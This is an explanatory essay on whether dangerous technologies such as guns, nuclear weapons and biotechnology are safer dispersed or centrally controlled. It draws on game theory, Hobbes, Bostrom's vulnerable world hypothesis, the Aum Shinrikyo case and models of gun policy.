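# Distributed versus centralised control of dangerous technologies

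## The question and the terms it uses

Some technologies let one person harm many others. A society can respond with dispersal, which lets many independent people or bodies hold and use the technology without asking permission, or with central control, which lets one authority or a few decide who may hold or use it. Defenders of dispersal think the well-meaning majority can deter or stop the few who would do harm. Defenders of central control think an authority that restricts access protects that majority better. This disagreement comes up over firearms, nuclear weapons, biology, computer security and artificial intelligence (AI), and firearms are the easiest case to analyse.

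Suppose a town has to decide who may carry a gun. It can let everyone carry one, forbid guns to everyone, or arm only the police. Most residents are cooperators, who would not use a gun to harm others even if they stood to gain. A few are defectors, who would. A defector can be a lone criminal, a gang, a hostile state or the police force itself, and with other technologies it can also be an AI system. A holder is anyone who can use a gun at will. The controller is whoever exercises central control, here the town council acting through its police.

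The best case for letting residents arm themselves is that a victim may have no other defence when attacked. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer describes a woman whose unstable former husband has abused her before and outweighs her by 70 pounds. The police will not keep a car outside her house all night. A law that forbids guns to both of them leaves her at his mercy even if he obeys it, because he does not need a gun to hurt her. Advocates add that an attacker who thinks any victim might shoot back has a reason to leave everyone in the town alone. This is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than he would gain.

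McMahan, in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, replies with the example of prisons, where the conditions for arming people look ideal. Prisoners live among unusually violent people, and guards are often too far away to stop an attack in time. If arming everyone made people safe, prisoners with guns and no guards would be safer than prisoners with guards and no guns, and hardly anyone believes that. McMahan thinks the right of self-defence derives from a more basic right to physical security. On his view, a state that disarms both attackers and victims, and then protects the victims, violates nobody's rights so long as each person ends up safer. One reader of the essay, who had worked in San Quentin prison for five years, answered that 400 guards controlled 5,000 prisoners there mainly by playing them off against one another, and that he had no wish to live under a guard tower. He also quoted Thomas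 Paine, who granted that a world without arms would be balanced but added that "since some will not, others dare not lay them aside".

As Paine's remark suggests, a resident who buys a gun changes the risks for people who did not buy one, and both sides have to account for this. Economists call it an externality, a cost or benefit that one person's choice has for others. In an essay that Turtle Talk excerpted in *Why Gun ‘Control’ Is Not Enough* (2012), McMahan argues that as citizens arm, criminals get better weapons and become more willing to use them, so people with guns may gain while people without them become more vulnerable. Gun ownership could also benefit neighbours without guns, if burglars who cannot tell which houses hold a gun avoid the whole street.

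### The prisoner's dilemma

Externalities also explain how a town of sensible people can fail to protect itself. Suppose two householders, Ann and Ben, could hire a night watchman for 150, and he is worth 100 to each. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If Ann pays alone, she loses 50 and Ben gains 100 without paying. The figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which applies them to a radio station. Each cell of the table gives Ann's result first.

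| | Ben pays | Ben does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pays | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| Ann does not pay | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Ann does better by keeping her money whether Ben pays (100 against 25) or not (0 against −50). Ben reasons the same way, so nobody hires the watchman, and both get 0 instead of the 25 each would have had if both had paid.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners his freedom if he confesses and the other stays silent. The outcome in which neither householder pays is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium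 can still be worse for everyone than another outcome.

The watchman's protection is a public good. One household's safety doesn't reduce another's, and nobody can exclude a neighbour who hasn't paid. Policing and national defence are standard examples, and the temptation to benefit from them without paying is a standard argument for funding them through taxes. This argument is weaker for small groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes someone who would gladly avoid paying for a police service that millions support, but would join a local vigilante group if there were no police, because his own contribution to the group would make him noticeably safer.

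The same table describes two neighbours who would each rob the other given the chance, if "pays" is replaced with "stays unarmed". Being the only one with a gun is worth 100, being the only one without a gun is worth −50, and both end up armed. Game theorists say that a player who arms here "defects", which describes a move, but a "defector" in the town is a kind of person. The distinction matters because a cooperator may also arm out of fear.

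### Hobbes on fear

Thomas Hobbes built his case for government on that possibility in *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that people are nearly equal in their power to kill, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody can therefore rely on strength to keep what he has. When two people want the same thing they become enemies, and each knows that the other may attack him. The reasonable way to be safe is to strike first, which Hobbes calls anticipation. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by only defending themselves while the conquerors gather power. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, because people are known to be willing to fight and there is no assurance that they won't. Nobody farms or builds, because nobody can be sure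 of keeping what he produces.

Fear can lead even a peaceful person to arm. Suppose a cooperator has no wish to rob anyone, so that being the only one with a gun is worth 10 to her rather than 100. She prefers that both neighbours stay unarmed, which is worth 25. If the chance that her neighbour stays unarmed is *p*, staying unarmed brings her 25*p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average, and arming brings her 10*p*. Staying unarmed is better only if *p* is above about 0.77. In a town where a quarter of the residents are defectors who always arm, *p* cannot exceed 0.75, so every cooperator arms too, even though three in four residents want peace. If only a fifth of the residents are defectors, peace among the cooperators is possible but fragile. If one cooperator in twenty arms out of fear, *p* falls to 0.76 and the rest have reason to arm too.

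Hobbes did not think promises would help. A person who disarms alone leaves himself open to attack, and in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, chapter 17 of the same book, Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He did not think large numbers would be enough either. People who each follow their own judgement hinder one another, and a few who act together can subdue them. This directly challenges dispersal, which expects many separate holders to add up to a defence. His remedy is a common power, one man or one assembly, strong enough to punish anyone who attacks.

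If that power imposes a penalty of 80 on anyone who arms in the example, cooperators and defectors both do better unarmed, whatever their neighbours do, and cooperators no longer have a reason to fear or to arm. A penalty of 60 still makes every cooperator give up her gun, but a defector facing an unarmed neighbour gains by arming (40 against 25). If people expect to escape a penalty of 80 one time in four, the expected penalty is also 60. A common power that is only fairly good at catching people can therefore leave cooperators worse off than before, which is what opponents of gun bans fear.

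Scholars disagree about which game Hobbes was describing. John Rawls and David Gauthier read him as describing a prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that in a prisoner's dilemma both players prefer to attack whatever the other does, so fear plays no part in their choice. A rival reading uses the assurance game, in which each player prefers peace but wants to be sure of the other. Schaefer and Sohn think this is closer to the text, but peace is also an equilibrium of that game, so it cannot show that war is inevitable. Chung, in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), includes the uncertainty in the model and finds that universal conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer to cooperate, because nobody knows what type of person the other player is.

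The choice of model affects how much power the remedy needs. Hobbes wanted an absolute sovereign. If the trouble is mainly that people are uncertain about one another, a much weaker authority might be enough, and Chung's paper *Locke’s state of nature and its epistemic deficit* suggests a very limited state whose only task is to resolve such uncertainties. Most later political theorists have rejected the absolute sovereign, partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on free riding notes, unlimited power raises the stakes in every contest to hold it. Hobbes's own solution also has two gaps. He held that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who means to kill him. He also saw that kings, having no common power above them, keep their weapons pointed at one another, so a controller that brings peace to its own territory does not remove the threat from its neighbours.

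### Four things a town can disperse or centralise

Arguments about "control" run together four things that a town can put in many hands or in one authority's, more or less independently.

| | In many hands | In one authority's hands |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Every household has a working gun | The only guns in town are in the police armoury |
| The permission to use it | Anyone may carry a gun without asking | A clerk decides who gets a licence |
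| The power to punish misuse | Neighbours band together against a shooter | A court tries and sentences him |
| The means of defence | Each house has its own locks | Residents depend on a police patrol |

Mixed arrangements are the normal case. Cars stay with their owners, the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on public goods points out, partly because locks are cheap and partly because the government prosecutes theft, which is dispersed defence combined with central punishment. Hobbes describes the same mixture. His traveller rides armed and locks his doors at night, knowing all the while that there are laws and armed officers to avenge any injury done to him. People who cite Hobbes for the view that only the state should have weapons are stretching an argument about who punishes into one about who holds the capability. (He does write of conferring "all their power and strength" on the sovereign,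 so the stretch is not baseless.)

Many disagreements about guns have this form. Advocates of gun rights cite cities where violent crime rose after a handgun ban. McMahan answers that these figures show at most what happens when cooperative people surrender their guns and determined criminals keep theirs. The city withdrew permission to own handguns, but much of the capability remained. Another of his readers asked why, if bans fail to disarm criminals, a city should take guns from people who commit no crimes. The figures do not show what would happen in a city without guns, but a council that cannot remove the guns also cannot justify a ban by the benefits of removing them.

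Huemer's central example can cause a similar confusion. A killer breaks into a house, and an accomplice snatches the victim's gun before she can use it. Huemer thinks this is nearly as bad as killing her, and he says the same of laws that stop people from defending themselves. But the accomplice takes away the victim's means of defence and leaves the killer's capability intact. McMahan thinks the right comparison is a third party who disarms both of them and then protects the victim. The confusion is easy with guns because they serve for both attack and defence. A lock is useful only for defence, and where a technology has an equivalent of locks, a controller can restrict the weapon and distribute the protection.

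### What each side has to show

The case for dispersal draws on four premises.

- Defenders can act in time. The woman has to reach her gun before the man reaches her. More generally this turns on the offence-defence balance: how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders who have the same technology.
- Deterrence works on attackers. They have to expect resistance or retaliation, and they have to care about it.
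- Restrictions miss defectors, so that a ban disarms mainly the people who were no danger.
- Controllers abuse power, and a police force with the only guns in town may turn them on the residents.

The case for central control needs three.

- One defector can do great harm, enough to justify the burden that restrictions put on everyone else.
- Restrictions reach defectors. This is easier where the technology depends on a choke point, a scarce input such as enriched uranium through which an authority can control access.
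- The residents can hold the controller to its task.

The case for dispersal can survive the failure of some of its premises. A gun within reach may save a woman from a man whom no threat would deter, and the prospect of retaliation may protect someone who could never have drawn in time. If defence and deterrence both fail, the danger of an abusive police force is still a reason to distrust the police, but it isn't evidence that armed neighbours would do better. The case for central control fails unless the restriction reaches the defectors and the controller does no more harm than they would have done.

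## How the risk grows with the number of holders

The case for central control starts from the claim that one defector can do great harm. If so, the risk depends on the chance that at least one holder defects, which rises with the number of holders.

Suppose each holder has a chance *p* of misusing the technology in a given year, and holders decide independently of one another. The chance that one holder does not misuse it that year is 1 − *p*. The chance that neither of two holders misuses it is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance that none of *N* holders does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them misuses it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table shows this chance for a *p* of one in a million.

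| Holders | Average number of misuses a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

While the average number of misuses is well below one, ten times as many holders means about ten times the risk. More years raise the risk in the same way as more holders, so 1,000 holders over a century carry the same 9.5% risk as 100,000 holders over a year. Making people less inclined to misuse the technology reduces the risk by a larger proportion when there are few holders. Halving *p* halves the risk from 1,000 holders, but with 10 million it only lowers the yearly chance from 99.995% to 99.3%.

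### When holders are not independent, skilled or final

Holders' decisions are correlated if the same events, such as a war or a shared grievance, influence them all. Suppose that nobody misuses the technology in calm years, that each holder has a two-in-a-million chance of doing so in troubled years, and that both kinds of year are equally common. Each holder's average yearly chance is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one misuse among a million holders falls from 63% to 43%. In the extreme case, all the holders act together or not at all. The chance of any misuse is then one in a million however many holders there are, but when it happens a million people attack at once. With a million holders, the average is one attack a year in each case. Correlation therefore lowers the risk if a single attack would end everything, and otherwise it mainly concentrates the attacks in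 bad years.

*p* is lower when a technology is hard to use, because an attacker has to succeed as well as try. If one holder in a million tries each year and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, *p* is one in a billion, and a million holders pose the same 0.1% risk that a thousand did before. This multiplication assumes that skill and motive are unrelated. *p* is lower still if long training deters or weeds out people who want to kill on a large scale, but higher if such people seek out the training.

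The risk also depends on whether a society can survive an attack. With a million holders and an average of one attack a year, a society that a single attack would destroy has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten years. If each attack instead kills ten people, the society loses about a hundred people in that time, and it can catch attackers and build defences between attacks. It might reasonably accept those deaths in exchange for the technology's benefits. Guns in a town are a survivable risk of this kind. More holders can also mean more defenders, which the formula ignores.

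### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if attacks became very destructive and very easy. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which it required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

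In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long, because other physicists will discover it too. The government could close every physics department, but some of the students it shut out would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would still be scattered across the landscape. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, people abandon the rest, and the state executes anyone caught with the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

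Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

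- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

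The apocalyptic residual consists of defectors whom deterrence does not reach, even if they are certain to be caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. He speaks of a type-1 vulnerability when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people make devastation extremely likely. (His other types include technologies that give states a reason to strike first.)

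The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could make a disease that would kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people would each destroy a city without having to coordinate, and the first attack would give others the idea.

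Bostrom doubts that improving people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation. If the number is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, and so on, cutting the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 lowers the risk by about 8%, because it prevents disaster only when the number needed lies between those two figures. Screening is more promising at first, while only people with expert training in certain laboratories can use the technology.

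The general solution Bostrom considers is policing and global governance. States would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would have to deal with states that refused to police their own people and states that had reasons to use the technology themselves. Bostrom grants that a despot could use both remedies. He treats the hypothesis as a reason to favour them but does not say whether they are desirable overall. He also does not claim that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

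### How long a civilisation would last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos extends the formula above over time to try to explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations. *E* is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and *P* is the yearly chance that each of them does so, whether from hatred, folly or ineptitude. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*). Setting this to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*).

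Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, and expects biotechnology to raise it. To estimate how far, he counted the author names on papers that PubMed, an index of medical research, lists under "genetic techniques". He found about 1.56 million names for 2008 to 2015, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. The third row of the table applies his formula to this smaller count, and the other rows use values he discusses.

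| *E* | *P* | Time until the risk reaches 1% | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 14 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 700 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 7 months | 39 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 10 years | 700 years |

The last row represents a future in which hospitals employ a million people who engineer viruses to treat patients. Sotos doubts that *P* could be as low as one in a billion, "given human nature". He also assumes that *E* stays constant. If *E* grew by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

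These results depend heavily on *P*, which nobody has measured. With 180,000 holders, lowering *P* from one in ten million to one in a billion extends the median lifetime from 39 years to about 3,900. The count of authors is also a rough estimate of *E*, because it includes people who might be able to exploit an undiscovered technique. Sotos says that far fewer people actually engineer organisms.

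In the model, the first attack ends civilisation and near misses have no effect. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) in which civilisation can survive attacks. It starts with ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and extinction takes 8,000 years on average. On those figures, about a thousand people would attack in the first year, so people survive that long only because the attacks leave a much smaller population with few attackers in it.

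Sotos calls his lifetimes a best case because, he argues, any spread in *P* around its average would shorten them. This is right if *P* differs between holders. One person who learns the technique in order to end civilisation has a *P* of 1, and the good character of everyone else offers no protection. But if all holders share the same unknown *P*, as in the example of calm and troubled years, the uncertainty raises the chance of survival.

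### Harm from well-meaning holders

Even a well-meaning holder can do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or releasing a genetically modified organism, and each will do so if he thinks it would do more good than harm. Everyone's judgement contains some random error. The step goes ahead if even one person favours it, so the outcome depends on the judgement of the most optimistic person.

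If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that somebody takes it is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Here *p* can be far larger than one in a million. In the paper's main example, the step has a true value of −1, and people's errors in judging that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone gets it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person gets it wrong rises to 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. If everyone relies on the same mistaken evidence, the errors are no longer independent and extra people add less risk.

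Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England in 1859 because he thought that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Holders can reduce the problem without a controller. They can pool what they know, hold a vote, or lower their own estimates of the benefit, as a sensible bidder at an auction does because the winner has probably overestimated the prize. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The suspension held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

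A single decision-maker is more likely to reject a beneficial step. If a step has a true value of +1, one person wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, while five people deciding separately all reject it about once in 10,000 times. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks brought about much of what people now regard as progress, and that a rule of conformity might not have improved history on balance. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not.

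Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions contain most of the damage. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug molecule does little harm, because later trials test for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody has yet set up a second check.

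### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* when it first circulated in 2018. Hanson says that many people in the technology world believe individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but that he has yet to see a data series showing this for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found that it rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong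 trend in the damage done by small actors. One commenter objected that people who steal a weapon don't pay what it cost to build.

Hanson also doubts that policy should be based on extreme scenarios. The unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent have to be weighed against those it would cause, and Bostrom says almost nothing about the second kind. This objection is fair, though Bostrom acknowledges the omission. The missing trend is weaker evidence against him, because his hypothesis concerns a technology that nobody has invented yet, and one would expect a flat record before a black ball. But anyone who thinks such a technology is near needs evidence from elsewhere. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to locate the dangerous ones in advance.

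### The record of small-group attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-documented case of a small group that tried to kill on a very large scale. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) studied the cult's weapons programmes, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that study's interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

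By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. The cult released what it believed to be botulinum toxin in 1990, and in 1993 it tried the toxin again, along with anthrax. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who had accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks this was most likely because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and that it would probably have failed at later stages anyway. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

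Aum killed about a dozen people with sarin, a chemical weapon, in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. At the launch of his report, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, Global Security Newswire, 2011). The cult's biological and chemical programmes had the same leader and the same aim, and it caused deaths with the technology that demanded less practical skill.

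The other well-known case is the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and media outlets in 2001. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, a University of Maryland paper, the sender was a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence facility. He had the competence Aum lacked, but he posted small quantities in envelopes. After these two cases, several public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. Bleek, writing about ten years after the letters, knew of no other non-state group or person that had tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon.

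The record suggests that few people have had both the wish to kill on a huge scale and the ability to do it with biology. It doesn't give a reliable rate of success, because even if half of all programmes that attempted this killed thousands of people, two in a row would both fail to do so a quarter of the time. It is also weak evidence of how common the motive is, because people who might have tried may have given up when they heard how hard it was.

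The rarity of past attacks is poor reassurance about a technology that supplies the competence to carry them out. If attacks have been rare because only one attempt in a thousand could succeed, removing that obstacle raises *p* a thousandfold, even if no one's motives change. Such a technology also removes whatever screening years of training provide. The effect of a real technology depends on how many of the obstacles it removes. If someone had given Aum a dangerous strain, the group would still have had to grow the bacteria, spread them and avoid infection.

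Aum also kept trying after each failure, which gave the authorities chances to stop it. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the cult's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

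## Whether arming ordinary people deters attackers

When more people hold a weapon, an attacker has more people to fear. Supporters of dispersal expect this fear to prevent more attacks than the extra holders commit. Whether it does depends on what attackers believe and want, how a fight would go, and what an attacker does after deciding against one victim.

### Four conditions for deterrence

Suppose a burglar expects to take goods worth 100 from a house, and being shot would be as bad for him as losing 1,000. He stays away if his expected loss is greater than 100. For armed residents to deter him, four things have to be true:

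- He expects that the resident may be armed.
- He cares about being shot.
- The resident can recognise him as an attacker in time.
- He cannot win by striking first.

Suppose the attacker thinks that 40% of residents are armed, that an armed resident would have an 80% chance of recognising him in time, and that the resident would then have a 50% chance of shooting him. His expected loss is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 160, so he stays away. The table weakens one condition at a time.

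| What changes | Expected loss | Does he attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | No |
| He thinks only 10% of residents are armed | 40 | Yes |
| Being shot would cost him only 500 | 80 | Yes |
| Residents recognise him in time on only 20% of occasions | 40 | Yes |
| He strikes first, so that armed residents manage to shoot him only 10% of the time | 32 | Yes |

Deterrence depends on what a burglar believes, so a gun he doesn't know about won't keep him away, though it can stop him once he is inside. A town might also deter burglars with a false reputation for being armed.

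Some attackers care too little about the consequences to be deterred. A man who values an attack at 2,000 will go ahead even if he is certain to be shot. The unstable former husband in Huemer's example may be like this, and so are the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

A burglar has to come to the house, where the resident may recognise him, but someone who sends anthrax by post doesn't have to go near the victim. A police investigation might identify the sender months later, but the victim can use a weapon against him only while he is within reach. If residents recognise attackers only 20% of the time, arming every resident raises an attacker's expected loss to 100, which is no more than the goods are worth.

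If the burglar can win by striking first, which Hobbes called anticipation, arming residents can make them less safe. With the figures in the last row, arming everyone raises his expected loss only to 80, so he still comes. But because he expects the resident to be armed, he now has a reason to bring a gun and shoot her before she can reach hers.

### Too many guns or too few

A burglar who avoids an armed household may rob the neighbours instead. Suppose he intends to rob either Ann or Ben, and the victim will lose 100. Owning a gun means a loss of 30, counting its price and the risk of accidents. The burglar can see which houses have guns, perhaps from window stickers, and prefers a house without one. If both houses have guns or neither does, he picks one at random. Each cell in the table gives Ann's average result first.

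| Visible guns | Ben arms | Ben does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ann arms | −80, −80 | −30, −100 |
| Ann does not arm | −100, −30 | −50, −50 |

Ann does better with a gun whether Ben has one (−80 rather than −100) or not (−30 rather than −50), and the same is true for Ben. So both arm, the burglar still robs one of them, and each is 30 worse off than if neither had a gun. This happens even though neither wants to hurt the other, because arming one household only diverts the burglar to the other, and that stops working once both have guns.

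Now suppose the burglar knows how many of the two houses have guns but not which ones. If one house has a gun, he is half as likely to come to the street, and if both do, he stays away.

| Hidden guns | Ben arms | Ben does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ann arms | −30, −30 | −55, −25 |
| Ann does not arm | −25, −55 | −50, −50 |

Each gun still costs 30, but it now saves its owner 25 and the neighbour 25. Ann is better off without a gun whether or not Ben buys one, and the same is true for Ben. So neither buys one, although each would be 20 better off if both did.

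The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured the effect of a hidden precaution in a 1998 study of Lojack, a radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves can't see which cars have one, so they are as likely to choose those cars as any others. Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack became available, while other crimes did not change appreciably. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people bought it. Visible precautions such as barbed wire can have the opposite effect on neighbours, because a thief who sees them can choose someone else.

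By this reasoning, a concealed gun protects strangers more than one worn openly, because criminals cannot tell who is carrying one. But a gun, unlike a Lojack transmitter, can be used to rob or kill, and a burglar who suspects hidden guns may start carrying one himself, which endangers even households without guns. The Lojack study is therefore better evidence for spreading hidden defences than for spreading hidden weapons.

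Economists usually recommend taxing a purchase that harms other people and subsidising one that helps them. In the example with visible guns, a tax of more than 20 would stop both households from arming, so nobody would pay it. With hidden guns, a subsidy of more than 5 would persuade both to arm. In *A note on the economic rationalization of gun control*, Chaudhri and Geanakoplos (1998) argue for control using a supply-and-demand diagram in which the demand for guns is subject to externalities. If each purchase makes the neighbours want guns more, a tax reduces demand both by raising the price and by leaving fewer neighbours armed.

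This argument supports a tax only if guns do more harm than good to people who don't own them. One estimate, from an abstract reproduced in *The Social Cost of the Second Amendment* (Blackman, 2012), associates 10% more gun ownership with 1% to 3% more homicides. A country could in principle have too few guns if most of them are hidden and burglars are easily frightened.

Guns also differ in who uses them. Mialon and Wiseman (2004), in *The Impact of Gun Laws*, model crime and self-defence together and find a rationale both for a right to bear arms and for regulating it. They suggest that severe punishment for gun crime might best protect potential victims' security and freedom. The burglar example shows why this could work. Suppose he can strike first only if he brings a gun, and that the extra sentence adds an average of 100 to his loss. His expected loss is then 132 with the gun and 160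 without it. Both are more than the goods are worth, and the law has taken nothing from the residents. But such a penalty also works only on people who care about the consequences and expect to be caught.

### When offenders keep their guns

Advocates of gun rights say that bans leave criminals armed. Wodarz and Komarova (2013), in *Calculating effective gun policies*, built a model to find out how much this matters. Their policy variable, *g*, is the share of the population that can legally and readily get a gun, from 0 under a complete ban to 1 if everyone can have one. In the model, *g* affects both the number of armed attackers and the chance that a victim dies.

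The share of offenders with guns is *g* + *h*(1 − *g*), where *h* is the share of those without legal access who get one anyway. Of the people who are allowed guns, a share *c* own one and have it with them when attacked. An armed victim's chance of dying, divided by an unarmed victim's, is *r*, so a gun that gives perfect protection has an *r* of 0 and a useless one has an *r* of 1. When one gunman attacks one person, the number of shooting deaths is proportional to

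[*g* + *h*(1 − *g*)] × [1 − *cg*(1 − *r*)].

Consider deaths as a fraction of what they would be if every offender had a gun and no victim did. Under a ban this fraction equals *h*, and if everyone has access it equals 1 − *c*(1 − *r*). A ban therefore leads to fewer deaths when *h* is smaller than 1 − *c*(1 − *r*). Suppose 90% of people carry a gun (*c* = 0.9) and it cuts their chance of dying to a tenth (*r* = 0.1). A ban then leads to fewer deaths if *h* is below 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The table gives the fraction as a percentage.

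| Who may have a gun | 10% of offenders stay armed under a ban | 40% stay armed under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 40 |
| Half the population | 33 | 42 |
| Everyone | 19 | 19 |

In one-on-one attacks, the best policy is always either to ban guns or to let everyone have them. When few people may have guns, each additional legal gun does a lot of harm, because an offender who gets one mostly meets unarmed victims. When guns are common, an additional one does less harm and more good, because offenders and victims who get one mostly meet armed opponents. A partial restriction can therefore be worse than either extreme. If 40% of offenders stay armed under a ban, restricting guns to half the population more than doubles the deaths compared with letting everyone have them.

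Wodarz and Komarova think real conditions favour a ban. They estimate *h* from interviews with 3,135 arrested people in England and Wales, where the law bans almost all private handguns and requires a police certificate for shotguns and rifles. About 8% had illegally possessed a gun in the past year, and 23% of those had taken one with them to commit an offence, which makes *h* about 1.8%. About 30% of American adults own a gun, so *c* is at most 0.3. With so few people armed, a ban is better unless more than 70% of offenders would keep their guns, even if a gun protected its owner perfectly. A partial restriction also reduces deaths at this value of *c*. If everyone carried a gun, carrying one would have to cut a person's chance of being killed more than fiftyfold for universal access to be better than a ban.

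Wodarz and Komarova acknowledge that the estimate of *h* may be too low, because people intent on violence are probably more likely to get a gun than the average arrested person. A country that already has many guns might also be unable to enforce a ban as well as England does. But *h* could be many times higher than 1.8% without changing the result.

Two of the model's omissions matter more for the dispute. It counts only people who are shot, so it leaves out a man who strangles his former wife because the law has left them both unarmed. It also leaves out deterrence. Offenders in the model attack just as often when their victims are armed, so it tests whether guns protect people during an attack, not whether they prevent attacks. On its estimates, fear of armed victims would have to prevent about 97% of gun attacks for universal access to be better than a ban, assuming 30% of people carry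 a gun that protects them perfectly. If 40% of offenders stayed armed under a ban, preventing 43% of attacks would be enough. These figures probably overstate how much deterrence is needed, since the model assumes that every offender would have a gun if the law allowed it.

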